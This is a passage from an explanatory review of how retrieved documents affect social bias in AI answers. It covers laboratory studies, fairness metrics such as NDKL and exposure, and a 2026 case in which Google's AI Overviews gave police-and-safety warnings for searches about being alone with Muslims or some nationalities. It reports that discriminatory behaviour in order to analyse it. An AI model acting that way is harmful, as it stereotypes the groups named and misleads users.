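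Parihar and Cheng's other two tests compare the tone of what a model writes about different groups. In one, the model answers questions such as how it feels about deaf people, and the score measures how much the emotions in its replies vary between groups. Llama's score fell from 0.50 to 0.36 with Wikipedia and to 0.44 with the web crawl, and it fell in all 13 categories. Mistral also improved on this test. These results are more consistent, but they are not evidence that the models make fewer unsupported assumptions about people, because an encyclopedia passage may just make every reply sound more like an encyclopedia.

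On the word-choice test, retrieval reduced Llama's score when the model answered directly but increased it when the model reasoned step by step first. When Parihar and Cheng asked Llama to explain its reasoning before choosing, it scored 2.77 without documents, almost the same as when it answered directly, and 3.41 and 3.53 with documents. They attribute the increase to reasoning giving the model a chance to justify a stereotype.

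The scoring method could account for part of that increase. Once a model has written an argument for one word, it usually gives that word a very high probability, which widens the gap that the formula measures. This can't easily explain why reasoning without documents made so little difference. The result also comes from a single run of one 2024 model that reasoned because it was prompted to. Biased documents also affected models trained to reason. With the stereotyped collection, o4-mini's BBQ score rose by 7.6 points, slightly less than the average rise across models, although its accuracy on settled questions stayed at about 96% with every collection. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, which Hu and colleagues class as reasoning models, scored higher on BBQ with every biased collection than without documents.

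### What could explain the disagreement

| Study | Documents | Can the model decline? | Effect of retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala | Stereotypes, reversed stereotypes or both | Yes | Depends on the collection |
| Hu and colleagues | Clean and biased examples from the test datasets | Yes, on BBQ | Mostly worse, even with clean text |
| Zhang and colleagues | Wikipedia or web pages | No, but "no" is always right | Worse in small Llama models, better in some others |
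| Parihar and Cheng | Wikipedia or a web crawl | No, on the main test | Better in Llama, slightly worse in Mistral |

Controlled testing has clearly isolated only one of these differences, the content of the collection. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala changed the sentences in the collection while keeping the model, questions and retriever the same, and the scores moved in the expected direction. Hu and colleagues' reading-score task supports the same conclusion. A study that fills its collection with stereotypes is therefore likely to find more harm than one that uses Wikipedia.

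It is less clear how much the effect depends on whether the documents concern the groups at all. A passage about chess openings, for example, might weaken the link between "chess player" and "Asian" by drawing the model's attention elsewhere. This could explain why ordinary text helped Llama in Parihar and Cheng's test, but neither they nor Zhang and colleagues report how many of the retrieved passages mentioned the groups or expressed a stereotype, so the explanation is still a conjecture.

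There is better evidence that model size matters, though only for ordinary text. Without documents, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B agreed with the same share of stereotypes, and retrieval raised that share only for the 8B model. The comparison is useful because the models come from one family and had the same baseline, but it is a single pair. Size did not protect against documents that state stereotypes. Among the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models, the stereotyped collection raised the gender score by 6.5 points at 3 billion parameters, 14.0 at 7 billion, 7.0 at 14 billion and 12.7 at 72 billion. Larger models may be better at ignoring irrelevant passages but no better at resisting relevant, prejudiced ones.

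The same answers can show more bias or less, depending on how "unknown" is treated. With the mixed collection, Qwen 2.5 7B's stereotype score, which counts every question, rose from 10.0 to 15.4, but the stereotyped share of answers that named someone fell from 77% to 71%. The second calculation is not quite the same as a forced choice, because the model named someone in a different set of questions each time. Still, a model's BBQ score can get worse because it answers "unknown" less often, which cannot happen in Parihar and Cheng's word-choice test. Nobody has yet run both tests with the same collection and models to find out how much of the disagreement this explains.

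Hu and colleagues count both refusals and answers that go against the stereotype as unbiased, but they count "unknown" as neither biased nor unbiased. This makes models that refuse often look less biased. Llama 2 7B refused about 10% of the questions even without retrieval, and the Llama 2 models looked fairer on BBQ than GPT-4o did.

A model's starting bias may matter because documents can displace some of its own leaning, as they seemed to in Kim and colleagues' political test. If so, the same documents could make a neutral model more biased and a strongly biased one less biased. Even the stereotyped collection lowered GPT-3.5's stereotype score on questions about age, from 41.8 without documents to 32.6. With the mixed collection, the four models with the highest starting scores on gender all improved, while eight of the other twelve got worse. Parihar and Cheng's results also fit, since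 Llama, which started with a higher score than Mistral, improved and Mistral did not.

Some of this pattern would appear by chance, because an unusually high first measurement tends to be followed by a lower one. The models also differ in many ways besides their starting bias. Comparing the base and instruction-tuned versions of the same Qwen model removes some of those differences. Across four sizes, the instruction-tuned versions started about 9 points lower on gender, but the stereotyped collection raised both versions' scores by about the same amount, 10.0 points for the tuned versions and 10.8 for the base ones. A model that looks unbiased without retrieval may therefore be just as easy to push towards stereotypes as one that looks biased.

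## What is known about the AI search products people use?

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the documents, the retriever and the prompt. People outside companies such as Google and OpenAI have no such control over the AI search products the public uses, although far more people read their answers. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) puts Google's traffic at 16 billion searches a day, so a bad answer to one search in a million would appear 16,000 times a day.

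### Why these products are hard to test

Measuring sensitivity requires knowing which documents the model received. For AI Overviews, the summaries Google generates above its search results, outsiders can see only the answers and the links they cite.

AI search products draw on the web, which changes every day and has no equivalent of Wikipedia's count of biographies by gender. Their retrievers are secret, and the cited links only partly show what the retrievers found. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), an audit of 55,393 trending searches, found that nearly 30% of the cited domains were missing from the first page of ordinary results, so an auditor can't treat those results as the model's context. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims in the Overviews. Those claims could have come from the model's training, from pages it received but did not cite, or from a misreading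 of the cited pages.

Overviews also do not always appear. In the same audit, 13.7% of searches produced one, compared with 64.7% of searches phrased as questions. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) notes this dependence on phrasing in its review of earlier audits. Shir Weinbrand's research at Australia's ADM+S Centre (2026) found Overviews for nearly half of a set of political and news searches. A missing Overview creates the same problem as a refusal in the laboratory. If searches about male scientists produce Overviews more often than matching searches about female scientists, comparing only the Overviews will miss that difference.

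The same prompt can also produce different answers in another country or an hour later. In many AI search products, the model writes one or more search queries instead of using the user's own words, so its own associations can affect which documents come back.

### The "alone with" searches

The best-known recent case concerns what an answer implies about a group, not how often it names the group. In *Reflections on Google's AI Overview for "am alone with a muslim" query*, the information-retrieval researcher Bhaskar Mitra (2026) describes seeing an Instagram post about Google's response to that search on 20 August 2026 and reproducing the result himself. According to screenshots quoted in Islam Channel's *I am alone with a Muslim*, the Overview advised anyone "feeling unsafe or facing an emergency" to leave the area or call 911, and to treat the Muslim person with "standard human respect".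 The search mentions no threat, so the warning resembles a wrong answer to one of BBQ's unsettled questions, where the model names a culprit without evidence.

When Mitra replaced "muslim" with "christian" or "hindu", he did not seem to get the same output. Others found similar differences between nationalities. Tangermann and Christian followed up a Reddit user's report in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups* (2026), an article for the news site Futurism. They searched for "I'm alone with an African" and got advice to lock the door, move to a safe place and call the emergency services if in danger. Shopifreaks' *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews* (2026), which summarises Futurism's reporting, adds that the same search with "Brit" returned suggestions to offer tea and remark on the weather.

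In France, the comedian Alicia C'est Tout filmed herself searching in French, as Saliou describes in *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans, Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude* (2026). When the search was about an Italian man, the AI Overview recommended enjoying his Italian charm and trusting one's intuition if one felt unsafe. When it was about an Algerian man, the answer included police numbers by the second sentence. *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (Euronews, 2026) reports that accusations of racial bias had spread across the French media by 27 August. *Call The Police* (Outlook India, 2026) reports a further test by the German broadcaster DW.

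| Tester | Warning | Different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mitra | Muslim | Christian, Hindu |
| Futurism, in Tangermann and Christian and Shopifreaks | African, Indian, Pakistani | British |
| Alicia C'est Tout, in Saliou | Algerian | Italian |
| DW, in Outlook India | Indian, Colombian, South African | German, British |

In the nationality tests, people from Africa, Asia and Latin America got warnings, while western Europeans got something milder. "Indian" produced a warning in two tests, but "Hindu" did not in Mitra's, although most Indians are Hindus. The model may respond to particular words rather than consistently associate warnings with the people they describe, or the difference may be chance.

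The result of any single test could well be due to chance. Mitra thinks the results almost certainly vary with the user, the place and the time, and that Google may sample from the model's possible responses instead of always showing the most likely one. If every "alone with" search had an independent one-in-two chance of a warning, whatever the group, someone who tried the three religions once each would see a warning only for Muslims one time in eight. People also share striking screenshots more readily than dull ones. Still, several testers in different countries found nationality differences in the same direction, so chance is unlikely to explain all of them.

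### Was it the pages or the model?

Islam Channel quotes a reply on X in which Google agreed that the results "aren't what they should be", and said that they varied a lot between searches and that the warnings "aren't unique to any one group". The last point doesn't resolve the complaint, because a few groups could receive most of the warnings even if every group received some.

Google also told Futurism that the word "alone" had triggered a safety flag, according to Shopifreaks. That could explain why warnings appeared at all, and it fits the warning about being alone with someone from Virginia Beach, which remained after the nationality answers became neutral. But "alone" was in every version of the search, including those about Christians and Britons. The flag can't explain a difference between groups unless it also depended on the rest of the search or another part of the system added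 the difference.

The retrieved pages could have caused the warning. A search that combines "alone" with one nationality may find crime reports, while the same search with another may find travel advice or jokes. There is some evidence that retrieved pages can affect this answer. Islam Channel reports that the Overview later described being alone with a Muslim as "completely normal, safe" and mentioned the controversy itself. A model trained before August could not have learned about the controversy in training, so that text must have come from newer pages or from something Google added. This does not show what caused the original warning.

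There is also evidence that the language model itself contributes to the bias. Saliou extended the French test to the chatbots Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude. To varying degrees, all three seemed to favour the Western nationalities she tried over several African ones, and all three presented *gitans* (a French term for Roma people) as dangerous. She attributes such results to biases built into language models. If three companies' models share an association, Google's retriever is probably not its only source. However, chatbots can also search the web, so the comparison isolates the model only if search is off.

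In July, Google explained a similar complaint differently. Users had noticed that the Overviews for "is it ok to only want a white doctor?" and the same question about a black doctor took different approaches. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026) reports that Google said the response was "picking up particular web pages" for that search, and that Gemini did not answer that way. Comparing answers with and without the pages is the right kind of test, but this comparison is also imperfect because the Gemini chatbot may run a different version of the model under different instructions.

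The August fault therefore can't be traced to the pages alone or to the model alone. Google's explanation points to a safety flag, which none of the laboratory systems described earlier had. Google could settle the question by saving the pages retrieved for the Muslim and Christian searches, then running each search several times with each set of pages. If the warning depended only on the pages, retrieval would be at fault. If it depended only on the word in the search, the cause would be the model or the flag. If it appeared only when the search containing "muslim" used the pages originally retrieved for it, the cause would be retrieval combined with the model or the flag.

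The correction may not have lasted, or may not have covered every language. On 2 October, Life.ru's *С белорусом — отдыхать, с аварцем — искать полицию* (2026) reported that Overviews again gave sharply different advice when one word changed. The headline means "With a Belarusian, relax; with an Avar, look for the police". Avars are a people from Dagestan, in southern Russia. This single report, from a Russian news site that receives state funding, is weaker evidence than the August tests, which several outlets carried out separately.

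### Following a question from search to citation

Some products show more of their intermediate steps. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, tracked what five AI models searched for, found and cited when asked about the US Senate elections. They asked every model the same simple question about each of the 35 races on each of the 18 days before the vote, from 17 October to 3 November. They recorded more than 15,750 answers, about five per model, race and day. They studied news and other information sources, but the method would also suit a study of protected groups.

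The models already differed in what they searched for. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6%. GPT and Gemini rarely searched for polls and focused on the candidates' positions, while Grok looked up the candidates, the issues and how to vote. With roughly 3,150 answers per model, chance does not explain a gap as large as Claude's.

The models also cited different kinds of sources. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites, mostly state election offices, and almost a fifth were to the candidates' own campaign sites. Claude almost never cited either. Over half of its citations were to news, and it also used Wikipedia and polls. The news outlet cited most often was AP for GPT, Yahoo for Claude, PBS for Gemini and the New York Times for Grok. Some models cited Kalshi, a market where people bet on events, more often than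 any site that averages polls. Most pairs of models shared less than 10% of their sources when asked the same question on the same day, so a finding about one product is weak evidence of which sources another will use.

Recording each step helps to locate a fault. If an answer from Claude omits a candidate's position, the most likely reason is that the model never searched for it. If it found suitable pages but cited none of them, the omission happened after the search. The same reasoning would apply to a question about leading novelists. If women made up 40% of the novelists on the pages the model found but only 20% of those on the pages it cited, the model's selection would have halved their share, and a more balanced search engine would not necessarily have helped.

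The first step matters for groups because a model may search for the people it already associates with a topic. If it responds to a question about novelists by searching for Hemingway and Faulkner, the results will be about men even if the search engine treats everyone alike. The laboratory equation treats the retrieved documents' bias and the model's own bias as separate inputs. In a product whose model writes the searches, the second can feed into the first. Let r be how far the documents' score moves when the model's own score moves by one. The equation then becomes:

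answer bias = s × (documents' bias from a neutral search) + (1 + s × r) × model's own bias

If the sensitivity s is 0.8 and r is 0.5, both invented values, the model's own bias is multiplied by 1.4. The sensitivity experiments can't be used to estimate r because their retrievers searched with questions set by the researchers.

Naphade's test suggests that a model may cite a page that had no effect on its answer, so citations do not prove influence either. An audit of this kind can show where a group drops out of the sources, but to show that a particular page changed the answer, someone would still have to remove the page and run the question again.

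### What other audits have measured

*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025), which covers searches about baby care and pregnancy, reported that there were few audits of generative search engines. Several have appeared since, but they mostly examine when summaries appear and how reliable they are. The four research questions in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, for instance, are about when Overviews appear, how good their sources are, whether the sources support the claims, and how Overviews affect publishers.

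*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) looked for AI-generated pages among the sources cited by four search engines, mainly from US developers, in response to questions about politics and health. It leaves other languages, region-specific questions and a closer analysis of source bias to future audits. The researchers could not fetch the content of 16.2% of the cited sources, which appeared to include videos and images on Facebook. If pages about some groups or countries are more often in those formats, an audit that drops them will underestimate the share of sources about those groups or countries.

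*Who Gets Cited?* (2025) covers gender, but it examines how language models select references, not a public search product. The nationality tests from August come closer to an audit of group treatment. Their design is sound because they compare matched searches on real products, but a few searches per group cannot give a reliable rate. They also used only one kind of question, about personal safety, so they do not show whether the same products name fewer women when asked for novelists or cite fewer African sources when asked about African history.

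Laboratory results cannot show how skewed documents affect an AI search product's answers, because the size and direction of the effect depend on pages, search queries and safety rules that outsiders cannot see. Even if researchers measured precisely how strongly a current model responds to skew, they could not predict the product's answers without also knowing the balance of the pages it retrieves for the questions people ask.

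## How should the skew be measured, and against what balance?

An auditor who can see every page behind an AI search answer must still choose a measure of skew and a balance to compare it with, and either choice can change the verdict. Suppose a retriever returns five biographies, three of men followed by two of women. The auditor could find that this list favours men or that it favours women, depending on whether they count documents or weight them by rank, and whether they take women's proper share to be a half, a third or a fifth.

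### Scoring a retrieved list

The simplest measure is each group's share of the documents, regardless of their order. Women have two of the five documents, or 40%, which gives a bias score of −0.2.

Rank-weighted exposure gives higher places more weight. A common choice for the weight of place i is 1/log₂(i + 1), which falls quickly at first and then more slowly:

women's exposure = total weight of the places held by women's documents / total weight of all places

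The third measure is normalised discounted KL divergence, or NDKL. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, developed it at LinkedIn for the lists of candidates that recruiters see. It compares the group mix with a target in the top one, the top two and so on down the list, then averages the results. If women have a share p of the first i documents and their target share is t, the divergence at place i is:

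dᵢ = p × ln(p/t) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − t))

A term in which the actual share is zero counts as zero. The average uses the same weights as exposure:

NDKL = Σ [dᵢ / log₂(i + 1)] / Σ [1 / log₂(i + 1)]

The table works through the list with a target of 50%.

| Place | Document about | Weight | Women's share so far | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | 1.000 | 0% | 0.693 |
| 2 | Man | 0.631 | 0% | 0.693 |
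| 3 | Man | 0.500 | 0% | 0.693 |
| 4 | Woman | 0.431 | 25% | 0.131 |
| 5 | Woman | 0.387 | 40% | 0.020 |

The weights add up to 2.948, so women's exposure is (0.431 + 0.387)/2.948, or 28%. The NDKL is 0.52. If the two women were ranked first, their share would still be 40%, but their exposure would be 55% and the NDKL would be 0.40.

An NDKL of 0.52 is hard to interpret without knowing the possible range. With this target, a list of five can score from 0.25, if it alternates between men and women, to 0.69, if all five are men. No list of five can reach the perfect score of 0, because the first place has to go to one group or the other.

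NDKL also doesn't show which group is favoured. Swapping the men and women in the list leaves it at 0.52. Geyik and colleagues acknowledge this, and *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023) gives it as one reason NDKL is hard to interpret. The sign of Geyik and colleagues' simpler measure, skew, does show the direction. Skew is the logarithm of the ratio of a group's actual share to its target share, so here it is ln(0.4/0.5) = −0.22 for women. Haque, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Fair RAG*, use a signed version of NDKL to estimate the skew that remains in a retrieved list.

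KL divergence is infinite if a group's target share is zero and one of its documents appears. Its value also changes if the actual and target shares swap places in the formula, and the hiring survey prints them in the opposite order from Geyik and colleagues. Taken literally, the survey's formula would give an infinite value for every list of individual documents, because at least one group is always missing at first place. *A Versatile Framework for Evaluating Ranked Lists in terms of Group Fairness* (2022) prefers Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has the same value in either order and is always finite.

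### Should rank count when a model is the reader?

Discounting exposure by rank makes sense for recruiters, who may never reach the bottom of a list, but a language model processes the whole context. Dehghan and McDonald therefore give every retrieved document an exposure of 1, which puts women's exposure in the example back at 40%.

Equal weights may be wrong too, since Zhao and colleagues found that position weights differed between models and topics. Weights measured for each model and topic could replace the assumed ones. For example, if a model had position weights of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the two women's biographies would have a quarter of the total influence. If the weights ran in the opposite order, the two biographies would have 63%. The same list could therefore be skewed towards men for one model and towards women for another. Measured weights are more relevant to the answer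 than either convention, but they require new experiments for each model and type of question.

### Named, chosen or cited

An auditor can use the bias score or Wu and colleagues' group disparity when the model has to choose between two candidates, and can count the people it names when it writes freely. That count can mislead because it ignores how much the answer says about each person. An answer that gives one man three paragraphs and mentions four women in a single sentence would count as 80% women.

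Skew can also be measured from citations. Tikoo's test required the model to cite an article title for each person, then recorded the gender of the people in the cited articles. This is easy to automate, but whether a model cites a document can depend on more than its content. Dehghan and McDonald describe earlier work by Abolghasemi and colleagues, who found that labelling documents as written by a human or by AI could bias models towards the human-written ones.

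The gap between retrieval and generation is the difference between comparable measures of the documents and the answer. For Tikoo's standard ranking, the gap was only 0.9 percentage points, which means that the generator passed on the skew almost unchanged, not that the answers were balanced. A large gap does not always mean that the skew grew. If women make up 40% of the retrieved list and 60% of the answers, the gap is 20 points, but both shares are 10 points from an even split. Tikoo therefore also records whether the distance from an even split grew or shrank.

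### Answers that may name nobody

Counting people or choices does not work for a question such as what factors have shaped a topic. The answer might name nobody and still draw mostly on text about one group. Avula, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Fairness Gap Between Retrieval and Generation in RAG Systems*, propose a measure for this case. The researchers, who were at Amazon, give each retrieved passage credit for the sentences it supports:

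weight of passage j = Σ over sentences i of (centrality of sentence i × support from passage j)

Centrality is a sentence's average similarity to the other sentences in the answer, so a sentence on the main theme counts for more than an aside. Support is 1 if an automatic checker judges that the passage implies the sentence, and 0 if not. Avula and colleagues rescale the weights so that their total matches the total of the rank weights. They then calculate the same loss for the retrieved list and the answer:

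loss = Σ over groups of (exposure − target exposure)²

Suppose the five biographies lead to a three-sentence answer, and the sentences have centralities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4. The first man's biography supports the first two sentences and the first woman's supports the third. His biography gets a weight of 1.6 and hers gets 0.4, so women have 20% of the exposure in the answer, compared with 28% in the list. With exposure expressed as shares and a target of half, the loss rises from 0.10 for the list to 0.18 for the answer.

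Avula and colleagues wrote eight question templates for asking a model to explain, analyse, evaluate or speculate about a topic, and applied them to 46 topics from the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track, giving 368 questions. They gave Llama and Mistral models 8, 16 or 32 passages, ranked by either BM25 or an embedder called BGE.

The answers had a higher loss than the retrieved passages at every context size, and the gap was widest with 8 passages. The answers' loss closely followed the passages' loss, with a slope of 0.97 for 8 passages, 0.80 for 16 and 0.77 for 32. These slopes are a different measure from the sensitivity in the earlier experiments. The loss squares the difference from the target, so it cannot show which group benefited.

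Squaring may also create part of the gap. Suppose eight passages have equal weight, four about women and four about men, so the loss is zero. An answer that draws on only one passage, chosen at random, gives all its exposure to one group and has a loss of 0.5. Over many questions this system would treat the groups equally, yet its average loss would be 0.5. Answers usually draw on fewer passages than the model received, so some increase would appear even if the model ignored group. Comparing the answers with ones based on randomly chosen passages would show how much of the gap this effect explains, but Avula and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

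The same problem affects their conclusion that larger models produce fairer answers. A larger model might use more of the passages, which would lower its loss without changing how it treats groups. Loss also did not always fall as model size increased. With eight passages, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model had a higher loss than both the 1-billion and 8-billion versions.

The type of task mattered only with 32 passages, where questions asking for explanation or speculation had slightly lower losses than those asking for evaluation. The measure also leaves out any sentence that no passage supports, so if a model adds a paragraph about famous men from memory, the score doesn't change.

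### Exposure, utility and attribution

A group's documents can fill the context without helping the model, and they can help it without supporting the final text. Dehghan and McDonald measure these possibilities separately. Exposure counts the group's documents in the context. Utility is how much each document improves the answer when the model receives it alone:

utility = max(accuracy with only this document − accuracy with no documents, 0)

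A document's attribution score is 1 if a separate language model classifies the document as implying the generated answer, and 0 otherwise. For each measure, a group's share is the sum of its documents' scores divided by the total for all groups.

A document that raises accuracy from 20 to 26 has a utility of 6, but one that lowers it from 20 to 12 has a utility of 0, the same as a document that changes nothing. Utility therefore can't be used to detect that one group's documents are misleading the model. Attribution can also miss a document's contribution. A generated article that combines facts from three documents may not follow from any one of them, in which case all three score 0. Avula and colleagues avoid this by checking each sentence separately.

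Dehghan and McDonald used these measures to study whether retrieval helps some kinds of question more than others. They chose Wikipedia articles about cities, geography and military history, and had Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B write an article from its title or a title from its article. They tested each model alone and with ten documents from one of three retrievers. They measured accuracy with ROUGE-L, which scores overlap with the real text from 0 to 100, based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order.

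They divided the articles into four groups by the age of the subject, and did the same by popularity, by the age of the article and by the first letter of the title. None of these is a protected characteristic.

The gain from retrieval differed between the group that gained most and the group that gained least by between 1.4 and 36.7 points. The largest difference among the 144 combinations was between popularity groups, when Gemma wrote titles for geography articles using BM25. The accuracy gap between the popularity groups shrank in that case, from 24.8 points to 13.9, even though the difference in gains makes it look like the clearest case of unfairness. These figures imply that the group that gained most started at least 22.8 points behind the group that gained least and finished at least 11.9 points ahead.

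Dehghan and McDonald treat equal gains from retrieval and equal accuracy afterward as two standards of fairness. A system can meet both only if the model was equally accurate for every group before retrieval, because equal gains leave any existing gap in place. A user who wants a good answer whatever the subject has more reason to care about equal accuracy.

By that standard, retrieval usually made things worse. When Llama wrote geography articles, the accuracy gap between popularity groups rose from 5.7 points to almost 15 with each retriever. Most of the clear exceptions came from Gemma's titles. For military history, one retriever cut the gap between subjects of different ages from 10.8 points to 1.6. For geography, another cut the gap between older and newer articles from 25.6 to 3.6.

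However, the title results are probably noisy. There were only 144 geography questions, or about 36 per group, and the real titles averaged 2.2 words, so a single wrong word could change a score a lot. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 40 points, the best and worst of four groups served equally well would typically differ by about 14 points through chance alone.

The alphabetical groups are a useful check because a title's first letter should have little to do with accuracy. Yet without retrieval, Gemma's accuracy on geography titles differed by 20.7 points between letter groups, close to the 24.8 points between popularity groups. The two effects are easier to tell apart for geography articles with retrieval, where the gaps were 7 to 12 points between letter groups and 15 to 21 points between popularity groups, so popularity probably does matter there.

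Dehghan and McDonald also tested whether groups with more exposure, utility or attribution had more accurate answers. Some correlations were positive and others negative. Each compared only four groups, and two unrelated rankings of four groups would match exactly or be exactly reversed one time in twelve. They averaged the results over three retrievers, but this adds little independent evidence if the retrievers return similar documents.

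### Changing only a demographic cue

An auditor can also look for bias without setting a target. Software engineers use metamorphic testing when they don't know the correct output but know that a certain change to the input should not affect it. People did this informally with the "alone with" searches, changing one nationality or religion and comparing the answers.

Oliveira, Vergilio and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Fairness Testing of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, did this systematically. They took 100 short texts and made 21 versions of each by adding a term for race, gender, sexual orientation or age. A small embedder retrieved four online comments for each version, and three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters judged whether the text was positive, negative or neutral. The main measure was:

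violation rate = versions with a different output / versions tested

The number of toxic comments among the four retrieved changed in 29.1% of the 2,100 comparisons. The final judgement changed in 18.0% for Mistral 7B, 30.2% for Llama 3.2 3B and 33.0% for Nemotron 8B.

Oliveira and colleagues' counts do not support their conclusion that most of these faults begin in the retriever. About 74% of the changed judgements came from comparisons in which the number of toxic comments had stayed the same. Across the three models, the judgement changed in 24% of cases when that number changed and in 28% when it did not. These figures don't rule out the retriever as the cause, because it could have returned different comments with the same number of toxic ones. Running the models again with the original comments and only the demographic term changed would separate the retriever's effect from the model's.

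In a second experiment, they measured the retriever more directly, using 99 general questions and passages from Wikipedia. They compared lists of five passages by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of passages two lists share divided by the number of distinct passages across the two. With ordinary retrieval, the similarity averaged 0.33, which corresponds to sharing about half of the five passages. It was 0.20 for terms about race, or fewer than two shared passages, and 0.55 for terms about age.

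Some of these changes altered the answer completely. The Llama model's first response to a question about what everyone loves was that there was too little information. When the term "non-binary" was added, its output was that God is universally loved, with a citation to Thomas Aquinas. This difference is clearly a fault, but it is hard to say that it favours or harms non-binary people. A violation rate counts any change, whether or not it leaves anyone worse off.

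The experiment also does not show how much of the instability is specific to demographic terms. Adding any word to a short text changes its vector, and "vegetarian" or "left-handed" might have changed the results just as often. Oliveira and colleagues did not report a control with neutral words. Comparing the demographic terms with each other helps a little. "Gay" changed the retriever's toxic count for 42% of texts and "straight" for 25%, a difference of about 2.6 standard errors, but this is one pair picked from many.

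The choice of terms can also distort the overall result. *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, an earlier report on the same tests by Oliveira, Silva and Fontão, named racial cues as the predominant cause of violations. But ten of the 21 terms were about race, and in the retriever test the violation rate per comparison was lower for race (28.8%) than for sexual orientation (35.6%).

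Metamorphic tests can also miss skew in who gets named. A system that recommends nine men and one woman to every user passes, because its answer doesn't depend on who is asking.

### Labels, judges and missing answers

All measures that compare groups depend on knowing who each document or answer is about. Ekstrand and colleagues found gender labels in Wikidata for 99.98% of Wikipedia biographies, but only 74% of people in Wikidata have a country of citizenship listed. If labels are missing more often for some regions, dropping unlabelled people will make those regions look rarer than they are.

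If a labeller mislabels a share e of women as men and the same share of men as women, the measured bias score is the true score multiplied by 1 − 2e. With 10% errors, a true score of −0.8 appears as −0.64. If the errors affect only the documents' labels, the documents seem to vary less than they do, so the estimated sensitivity is too high. With 10% errors, a true sensitivity of 0.8 would appear as 1.0.

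Using a language model as the judge makes such errors more likely when the categories are matters of opinion. Kim and colleagues' political labeller, for example, often disagreed with human annotators. Using a model to attribute parts of an answer to source documents has the same weakness. If the judge is better at recognising paraphrases of text about well-known people, it will attribute more of the answer to documents about them, and the generator will seem to favour them.

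Most of the studies also reduce gender to two categories. The TREC track has separate categories for non-binary people and for articles whose subject has no known gender. In the two-group bias score, a biography of a non-binary person counts as neutral, so a collection could lose all of these biographies without becoming more skewed by that measure. NDKL can include any number of groups, but only if someone sets a target for each.

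Checking one characteristic at a time can miss that a combination is absent. A list with two European women and two non-European men is balanced by gender and by region, but contains no non-European women. The TREC track measured combinations to avoid this. Its main evaluation combined enough characteristics to create over 11 million possible groups. The 27 entries in one of its tasks all scored between 0.44 and 0.52 on fairness, where 1 is perfect, and rankings based on relevance alone scored highest. With this many groups, the score may barely change when results improve for any one of them.

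Refusals pull the bias score towards zero. They need to be counted separately for each group, because a system could give balanced answers and still refuse more often when the question concerns women. Refusals also improve results on metamorphic tests, because a system that refuses every version of a question never changes its output.

### Choosing the target

Every measure except the cue test needs a target balance. Geyik and colleagues don't prescribe one, but suggest that it could come from a population, a legal mandate or a voluntary commitment.

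Equal shares are the natural target when many answers would be equally good. If a user asks for five novelists, there are enough good novelists of either gender to fill the list, so a shortage of women can't explain why a system keeps naming men. But groups can differ in how relevant they are to a topic, and Ekstrand and colleagues rejected equal exposure as the sole target because it would ignore such differences. One can still defend equal shares by applying them only to questions designed to have no single right answer, as Zhao and colleagues do. They say that even on these questions, meeting the target does not show that individual answers are fair.

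Population shares suit questions on which everyone's experience could matter, such as how people prepare for floods. They also avoid judging a collection written mostly in rich countries by its own makeup. But a retriever can't give a region its population share if the collection has nothing relevant about it. Comparing the results with the target can still reveal that gap, though the people who maintain the collection would have to fill it. The target also depends on which population the auditor chooses. In an example from Geyik and colleagues, 32,000 men and 48,000 women are qualified for a job, so the target is 40% men, whatever the gender balance of the country.

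Each group's share of the relevant documents is a better target for testing the retriever alone. The earlier calculation for the occupation questions used this kind of target to separate GTE-base's skew from the collection's. Ekstrand and colleagues object that such a target would reward systems for reproducing Wikipedia's biases. That is a good reason not to judge the answers users see by this target alone. The objection matters less for an audit of the retriever, which can return only documents in the collection, provided that someone audits the collection too.

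The historical record is the right standard for closed lists, such as the list of popes, where adding a woman would make the answer false. Google had a similar problem with Gemini, which it had tuned to show a range of people. Some of the resulting images of historical scenes were inaccurate, and in 2024 Google temporarily stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

The historical record reflects who could enter a profession and whose work others chose to write down, so it is a poor guide to who deserves attention. If a model asked to name important physicists matched the past gender ratio, its answer would repeat that exclusion. A model should therefore use the record to establish who held an office or won a prize, but not to set how many women belong in a list of recommended names.

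The TREC track combined two of these standards. Ekstrand and colleagues wanted a target free of the biases in Wikipedia and society, but found no good data on what that would be for each topic. They settled on a compromise:

target = ½ × share among relevant documents + ½ × ideal share

The ideal was equal shares for each gender and, for location, shares proportional to the world's population. Each group's target was the average of its ideal share and its actual share of the relevant documents. If women have 20% of those documents, their target is (20% + 50%)/2, or 35%. Avula and colleagues used the same kind of target.

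The next table applies three targets to the list of three men followed by two women.

| Target for women | By share (40%) | By rank-weighted exposure (28%) | NDKL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, equal shares | Too few women | Too few women | 0.52 |
| 35%, the TREC compromise | Too many women | Too few women | 0.32 |
| 20%, share among relevant documents | Too many women | Too many women | 0.18 |

With the compromise target, the two measures differ on which group the list favours. Weighting the two halves equally is also a judgement. If the relevant documents had three-quarters of the weight, the target would be 27.5%, and the list's exposure would almost exactly match it.

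Researchers can make their results less dependent on such choices by publishing the number of documents about each group at each rank, along with the counts for the answers. Readers who prefer another target could then recalculate the skew. They would also need a relevance score for the list, because a retriever can meet any of these targets with documents that have nothing to do with the question. The TREC track multiplied fairness by relevance, so a ranking had to do well on both.

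## Can re-ordering the retrieved documents balance the answers?

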